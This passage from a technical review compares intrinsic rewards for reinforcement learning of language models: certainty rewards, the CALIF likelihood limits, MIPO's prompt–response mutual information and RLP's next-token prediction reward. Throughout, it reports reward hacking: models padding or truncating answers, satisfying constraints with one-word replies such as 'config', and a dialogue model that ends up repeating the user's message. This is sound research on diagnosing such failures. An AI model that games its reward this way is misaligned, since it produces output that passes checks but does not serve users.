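The two findings can both be true. A base model has more formatting mistakes to correct, so it can gain a lot in the first few steps. Its confidence may also be a worse guide to correctness, so further training may help it less and harm it more. Changing the mixture changes much more than entropy, including how well the model follows instructions, so the experiment can't show that entropy itself causes the gain.

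### Programs get shorter

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on code. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on 6,753 programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, training with real test cases reached 15.4% after 100 steps. Training with negative token entropy reached 16.6% after 30 steps but then declined, and training with self-certainty was down to 9.3% by step 200.

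All four certainty rewards tested shortened the answers, from an average of about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. The model trained with test cases still averaged about 5,300. Certainty also became less informative about whether a program was correct, because it rose for correct and incorrect programs alike and the two groups overlapped more.

These results conflict with He and colleagues' in two ways. Self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail on mathematics in their experiments, but it did worst here. Rewards that average over tokens also led their model to pad its answers, but led this one to shorten them. So a reward's formula alone doesn't determine how it fails.

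The starting model may explain the difference in length. A base model that writes short answers can lower its average entropy by adding predictable text, while a model that starts out writing thousands of tokens of hesitant reasoning can lower it faster by leaving that reasoning out. Shortening the reasoning may also explain some of the early gain, because many of the original answers probably hit the 8,192-token limit before they reached a program.

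### Simple form and shallow reasoning

A text is simple in form if it is short or repetitive, and a compressor can measure that. Reasoning is shallow if it leaves out checks and alternatives, however long it is. A fluent page with no check on its wrong first step is shallow, but it may be no easier to compress than a careful page. A correct proof followed by 50 copies of its last line compresses very well, but the copies don't make the reasoning shallower.

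The complexity bias directly predicts that answers will be simple in form. Explaining shallow reasoning also requires the observation that words such as "wait" appear at points of high entropy. A certainty reward therefore favours answers that never reach such a point, even if they are neither short nor repetitive.

Both problems can occur together. In Jin and colleagues' runs, answers became shorter, a measure of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, and reasoning-related words became less common. *No Free Lunch* reports a drop in the frequency of transition words, which shorter answers alone can't explain.

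Intuitor shows that neither is inevitable, at least early in training. Its 3B model wrote longer solutions as training continued, and it often began to explain its approach before writing code, even when the prompt didn't require it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a detailed derivation makes the model more certain of the steps that follow. A certainty reward can thus encourage or discourage reasoning, depending on whether the reasoning makes the model more or less certain.

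### Why more problems can make collapse worse

He et al. found that majority voting was less stable with more training data, although more data normally makes a model more robust. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable on sets of 128 or fewer problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The model also changed less on small sets. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512.

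Small training sets were safe even when the model's answers to them were wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. After 100 training steps, the model gave consistent answers to nearly all of them and got none right, yet its scores on two competition tests had gone up. They suggest that the model memorizes these few answers without changing its general behaviour. If so, the rise in test scores must have another cause, plausibly better formatting.

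#### A race between separate and shared changes

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of why the number of problems matters. In the model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + for problem $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives a signal from every problem.

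At first, half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so their effects on $v$ cancel. Random sampling soon creates a small imbalance. As long as the problems are undecided, which in the basic version means that the leading answer has a probability below about 79%, the imbalance feeds on itself. Once they have settled on their own answers, it dies away. More problems means that each takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Collapse occurs above roughly

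$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the random imbalance and $G$ is smaller for a more confident starting model. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and leading answers at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the model came to give the same answer to every problem.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The model never collapsed when it was built so that no change could push all its answers the same way. When Ding added such a shared effect back, collapse returned. Predictions of collapse based on the network before reward training were less successful. They matched the outcome in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk.

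The theory concerns majority voting, not certainty, and hasn't been tested on a language model. But Ding mentions a bias towards short answers as one possible shared effect. Under a certainty reward, such a bias might start without a random imbalance, because every prompt could push the model towards shorter or more repetitive text from the first update.

#### Where the training remains useful

The safest use so far is brief adaptation to a small set of problems. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of one mathematics competition, without answers, and scores rose and stabilized on both that competition and another. Prabhudesai et al. report a similar case with 30 AIME problems. The approach seems less safe for code. When Jin et al. trained on 279 programming problems, performance still declined, though more slowly than with the full set.

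Self-certainty training can also serve as a warm-up before training on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained for one pass with self-certainty and one with correct answers scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers. The difference is 14 problems out of 500, which could be chance. Jin and colleagues found no benefit on code. Their model scored 15.4% without a warm-up, about the same (15.1%) with a 50-step warm-up, and 12.0% with a 105-step warm-up.

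How long a model trains before collapsing can help predict how much it would gain from training on correct answers. He et al. trained seven models with majority voting and counted the steps until almost none of their rewards were accurate. The counts ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that lasted longest tended to gain the most. The test needs no answer key and used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would.

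### Why would certainty help mathematics and hurt pictures?

In their IRIS experiments, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding certainty made an image generator worse, while certainty rewards at first improve language models at mathematics. This may be because uncertainty means different things in the two tasks. When a problem has one right answer, some of the model's entropy is doubt about that answer, and removing doubt can help. Many different images would be good responses to a prompt for a cat, so most of the entropy there is variety among good images.

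The chain rule for entropy makes this more precise. Let $Y$ be a complete response and $A$ the final result it reaches. Then

$$H(Y)=H(A)+H(Y\mid A)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the result, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the variety of ways to reach it. Suppose a model gives the result 12 with probability 60% and 15 with probability 40%, and has 1,000 equally likely ways of writing out the solution for each result. Then $H(A)$ is 0.97 bits and $H(Y\mid A)$ is 9.97 bits.

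So even in mathematics, most of the entropy may be harmless variety. Majority voting acts only on $H(A)$, whereas a certainty reward acts on the sum. The reward can improve accuracy while it removes doubt, but it can also do damage by removing useful wording, checks and alternative methods. This would explain both the early gains in mathematics and the later decline. With a picture, there may be almost no doubt to remove, so the reward may only do damage.

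#### Evidence for and against

Some support comes from an experiment that selected answers without any training. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each task and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. Compared with choosing a response at random, this raised scores on the AIME 2025 competition for four of five models. It lowered scores for four of five on tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps. Such tasks usually allow more than one route to the goal.

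The contrast is weaker than it looks. AIME has only 30 problems, and three of the four gains amounted to less than one problem. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the same method lowered scores for four of the five models, even though its questions also have definite answers.

The position of the uncertainty also matters. Among responses sampled for the same question, correct ones tended to be uncertain earlier than incorrect ones, and choosing the response with the earliest uncertainty beat choosing one at random for all five models on all six benchmarks. Early uncertainty may come from the search for a method, and late uncertainty from doubt about the result. Prabhudesai and colleagues similarly found that low entropy near the end of a response was a much better sign of correctness than low entropy at the start. However, the entropy of the final answer's tokens was a poor guide to correctness,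 so doubt about the result does not simply appear in the tokens that state it.

The AlpacaEval result is the hardest to reconcile with this interpretation. The benchmark's requests are open-ended, yet Intuitor more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's score and beat training on correct answers. Much of that gain could come from a base model learning to respond properly to chat prompts, since Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already do so, rose only from 11.1% to 12.4%. AlpacaEval also judges only one response to each request, so its score would not show whether the model gives the same response every time it gets that request.

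The formatting results suggest that certainty helps with mathematics partly because the tests require a strict format, which pictures don't. In *No Free Lunch*, Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came without any increase in correct results, and He and colleagues' model improved after training on 32 wrong answers. Neither gain can come from resolving doubt correctly on the training problems.

In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. This applies to both mathematics and pictures. To isolate the effect of having one right answer, an experiment would have to train the same model with the same certainty reward on prompts that have one right answer and prompts that don't, and measure the variety and quality of its responses.

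## Can a language model's likelihood be corrected into a usable reward?

Even a small likelihood bonus can damage a model when a separate program checks part of its work. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added constraints, such as a ban on using any word more than five times. A program called a verifier checks whether a response meets the constraint, but not whether it answers the request. Models trained only on the verifier's result often satisfied constraints by writing almost nothing. For example, one model answered "config" when asked to explain a piece of code under the five-times rule.

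Such an answer is very improbable given the request alone, so Yoon and colleagues tried adding likelihood to the reward. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a response $y$ satisfies, the reward was

$$r(y)=v+\alpha\,e^{\ell(y)}\quad\text{if } v>0$$

and zero otherwise. Here $\ell(y)$ is the mean token log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, which sees the request without the constraints, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with quality rated from 1 to 10 by another language model. The last three rows concern CALIF, the method they developed next.

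| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Mean token log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

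The bonus replaced very short answers with long, repetitive ones, and quality was even lower than with no bonus. The share of distinct two-token sequences in the responses fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

A response at −1.50 gets a bonus of only about 0.02 and one at −0.68 gets about 0.05, while the constraints contribute up to 1. But when several responses satisfy the same constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO magnifies that difference when it divides by the standard deviation.

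### Setting limits on likelihood

CALIF still uses likelihood but stops rewarding increases in it. Before training, the frozen reference model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. It then scores both given the request alone, which produces a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. The reward is

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell(y)<\ell_0\\ v+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell(y)\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y)>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

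where $\mathbf 1[v>0]$ is 1 if the response satisfies at least one constraint and 0 otherwise. Suppose the limits are −1.6 and −1.2, and three responses satisfy every constraint. A terse one at −3.0 earns 1, an ordinary one at −1.4 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.7 earns nothing. (If the lower limit happens to exceed the upper one, no response gets the bonus, but those above $\ell_1$ still earn zero.)

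This resembles the two-sided typicality test, with separate limits for each request. Within the limits the bonus is flat, so making a response more predictable doesn't increase it. This probably explains why quality fell only to 3.51 without the upper limit, compared with 1.91 when the bonus grew with likelihood.

Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, training on constraints alone raised the share of constraints satisfied from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised the share to 34.6%, less than half that gain, but did not lower quality, which averaged 4.59. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while constraint-only training did so in 14.

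When Yoon and colleagues raised the KL penalty until Qwen3-1.7B kept its original quality, the model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, compared with 28.8% under CALIF. When they replaced the likelihood bonus with one based on a larger model's judgement, quality was slightly better but the model satisfied fewer constraints.

CALIF's upper limit is crude because it comes from one sampled response. If the reference model answered the same request again, the new response would have about an even chance of scoring above $\ell_1$, where the reward is zero. This noise may do little harm, since results barely changed when Yoon and colleagues estimated each limit from eight responses. Because the score is an average, a response can also stay within the limits even if half of it is repetition. If the first half averages −2.7 per token and the repetitive second half averages −0.1, the overall score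 is −1.4, which is inside the limits in the example.

CALIF also depends on the verifier. All responses within the limits receive the same bonus, so without the verifier GRPO would not favor any of them over the others. Likelihood here constrains a reward that comes from outside the model but can't replace it.

### Contrasting the right prompt with a wrong one

Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, use no verifier. Their method, MIPO, rewards pointwise mutual information, which Lee and colleagues approximate for images by comparing denoising errors:

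$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The denominator is the response's probability averaged over all prompts, which is hard to compute. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, use the response's probability after an empty prompt as a stand-in. MIPO avoids the calculation by training on pairs. The reference model writes a response $y_c$ to the prompt $x$ and a response $y_r$ to a random other prompt. Training then treats $y_c$ as the better answer to $x$, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from preferences. DPO minimizes

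$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the policy makes $y_c$ more probable and $y_r$ less probable, relative to the reference.

The best possible score for telling responses to $x$ from responses to other prompts is the log-ratio above, up to a constant for each prompt. With unlimited data and training, the policy would therefore become

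$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the language-model counterpart of classifier-free guidance, applied to whole responses, and it gives no advantage to stock phrases.

#### Results on questions with right answers

Nam and colleagues tested MIPO on two sets of school mathematics problems and two sets of science questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The fine-tuning column is for models trained to imitate their own responses, without contrast.

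| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on own responses | MIPO | Reinforcement learning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90.4 |

Fine-tuning made every model slightly or substantially worse, so the gains come from the contrast, not extra practice. But the contrast doesn't identify correct answers, because a wrong solution to the right problem contains the same names and numbers as a correct one, and both are much more probable with the right prompt. MIPO may mainly teach a model to pay closer attention to its prompt, which would help the weakest model most.

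The table also favors MIPO, because it reports the best result among different ways of choosing the rejected responses. For the smallest Llama model, reusing responses from elsewhere in the training set raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 51.7% to 60.1%. Generating new responses to random prompts, which fits the theory better, raised it only to 52.2%.

#### Results on personalized answers

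MIPO can also contrast answers written for different users. For example, a user with a doctorate in mathematics and a user in seventh grade should get different explanations of random variables. The preferred response takes the user's description into account, and the rejected one is generated with no description or a different one. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate against reference answers, as judged by a larger language model, rose from 39% to 75%. Qwen2.5-7B gained between 0.5 and 3.6 points on three benchmarks.

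Length may account for part of these gains. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer can accumulate more evidence that it fits the user. Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that model judges can favour long answers. In one of their examples, the original model explains a person's choice of lunch in one sentence, while the trained model gives four numbered reasons and a summary.

They also tried rewarding the log-ratio under the live policy, using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. This lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate on another benchmark from 63.5% to 39.7%, whereas MIPO raised it to 78.8%. A live policy can increase the ratio by making its responses less probable without the user's description, even if they are no more probable with it. Oyama and colleagues observed a similar change in a model that other developers had trained on ordinary preferences. On a fixed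 set of responses, its average log-ratio rose from 97.3 to 99.6 even though its log-likelihood given the prompt fell from −125.7 to −149.7, because its log-likelihood without the prompt fell further.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a frozen scorer is safer. But they changed the training algorithm as well as the scorer, and the live version slightly helped the smallest Llama model.

### Restating the prompt

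Copying from the prompt raises mutual information, and Bayes' rule shows that no response can do better than a perfect copy:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)\;\le\;-\log p(x)$$

because $p(x\mid y)$ can't exceed 1. The score reaches its maximum when the response reveals exactly what the prompt was, and a word-for-word copy of the prompt does that.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens that would take 8 bits each without context, so the maximum score is 160 bits. A copy in which each token has a probability of 0.9 given the prompt scores 157 bits. An answer of 100 tokens, each of which takes one bit less given the prompt, scores 100 bits. If the model copies the prompt before answering, the answer can add at most 3 bits, however good it is, because the copy already makes the answer as predictable as the prompt would.

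*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) used mutual information as a reward to make a chatbot's replies less dull. *DialoGPT* (2019) describes a later attempt with a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. Its reward was the probability of the user's message given the reply, which ranks replies to the same message exactly as mutual information does. The reward rose steadily, but the chatbot ended up only repeating the user's message.

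MIPO is less exposed to this because it trains on responses the reference model has already written. The policy never gets a reward for its own new outputs, so it can't learn to copy the question by trial and error. But if the reference model often restates a question before answering, training may make this more frequent. An accuracy test would catch a model that only copies the question, but not one that copies it and then answers correctly.

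### Predicting text that the model did not write

Both CALIF and MIPO score responses written by a model. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward a model for predicting real text. At a chosen position in a document, the model writes a chain of thought $c$, a passage of reasoning, before it sees the next token $x_t$. The reward is how much the reasoning improves the prediction of that token:

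$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\bar p$ is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts the token without reasoning.

Suppose $\bar p$ gives the real next token a probability of 0.2. One chain of thought raises this to 0.6 and gets a reward of $\log 3$, or 1.1 nats. Another makes the model 95% sure of a different token and leaves only 0.01 for the real one, so it gets −3.0 nats. A certainty reward would be higher for the second chain of thought.

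Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals a reduction in cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of real text:

$$\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p^*}[r(c)]=\mathrm{CE}\big(p^*,\bar p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)-\mathrm{CE}\big(p^*,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t},c)\big)$$

with $p^*$ the true distribution of the next token. This restores the link to data that self-likelihood lacks, because the document determines what the model has to predict. Repetitive reasoning earns nothing unless it helps with that. For this reason, He and colleagues classify RLP as an external reward, although it needs no labels or verifier.

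The comparison with $\bar p$ has no effect on training in the published algorithm. For each position, the algorithm samples 16 chains of thought and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. All 16 have the same $\log\bar p$, so it cancels, and only the likelihood of the real token after each chain of thought affects the update. The protection against reward hacking therefore comes from the real text and not from the slow averaging of $\bar p$, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the averaging helps.

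#### Results and related rewards

RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After all three versions went through the same further training on worked solutions and correct answers, the RLP version scored 42.5%, the ordinarily trained version 39.9% and the original model 39.3%. In another comparison, RLP on 170 million tokens reached 43.4%, while ordinary training used the same amount of computation to cover 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0%.

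The initial gain was much larger for a model with 12 billion parameters, whose score rose from 42.8% to 61.3% with RLP. After further training, its lead over the model without RLP shrank to 68.1% against 65.3%, so the usual training also supplies much of what RLP had added.

The small model averaged only 11.5% when its chains of thought were limited to 64 tokens, compared with 42.2% at 2,048 tokens. The best results came without a KL penalty, which fits the idea that the real text now anchors the model, although the runs were short.

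Other rewards use real text in similar ways. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives a reward only when the model predicts the next token correctly. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same text, RLP scored 43.4% and the all-or-nothing reward scored 41.7%. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards reasoning according to the log-probability the model then assigns to a reference answer, and finds that this works for both short and long answers. Rewarding the plain probability fails on long answers. If each token of a 300-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about $5\times10^{-91}$, and even a large relative improvement barely changes the reward.

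The reward depends on how well the model predicts real text, so if a document contains a mistake, the model gets more reward for predicting the mistake than for predicting the correct word. The chain of thought is not compared with real text, so it could become unreadable without lowering the reward, as long as it still helped predict the next token.

### Assumptions and length of training

CALIF assumes that the reference model already answers the request well when there are no constraints. If it answers badly, the limits mark out a range of bad answers, and a better answer that is also more probable could receive no reward. MIPO assumes less: a response written for the right prompt is usually better than one written for another prompt. It still needs a reference model that is sensitive to differences between prompts, and prompts that differ enough to provide a contrast. RLP has no fixed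 reference model, but it has nothing to reinforce unless some of the 16 chains of thought already help more than others.

None of these results shows what happens in long training. For comparison, majority voting took about 1,000 steps to collapse under He and colleagues' most stable settings. Yoon and colleagues trained CALIF for three or four passes through about 95,000 prompts. Four passes come to roughly 370 updates if their batch size of 1,024 counts prompts, or 3,000 if it counts responses. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used at most a billion tokens of text and applied the reward to only one token per document. Their runs on 170 million tokens took 200 steps.

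MIPO's learning curves levelled off after 6,000 to 7,000 steps, but these steps reuse fixed pairs and aren't comparable with reinforcement learning updates. The loss may also stop training well before the theoretical end point, because updates become very small once the difference inside $\sigma$ reaches 5 and the policy separates the pair with 99.3% confidence. The log-ratios that Oyama and colleagues measured averaged between about 40 and 110, so a policy that matched them would have to move much further.

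Long training would probably involve periodically replacing the reference model with the newly trained one. CALIF's limits would then move with the model, and each round of MIPO could strengthen habits from the previous round, but RLP's documents would stay the same.
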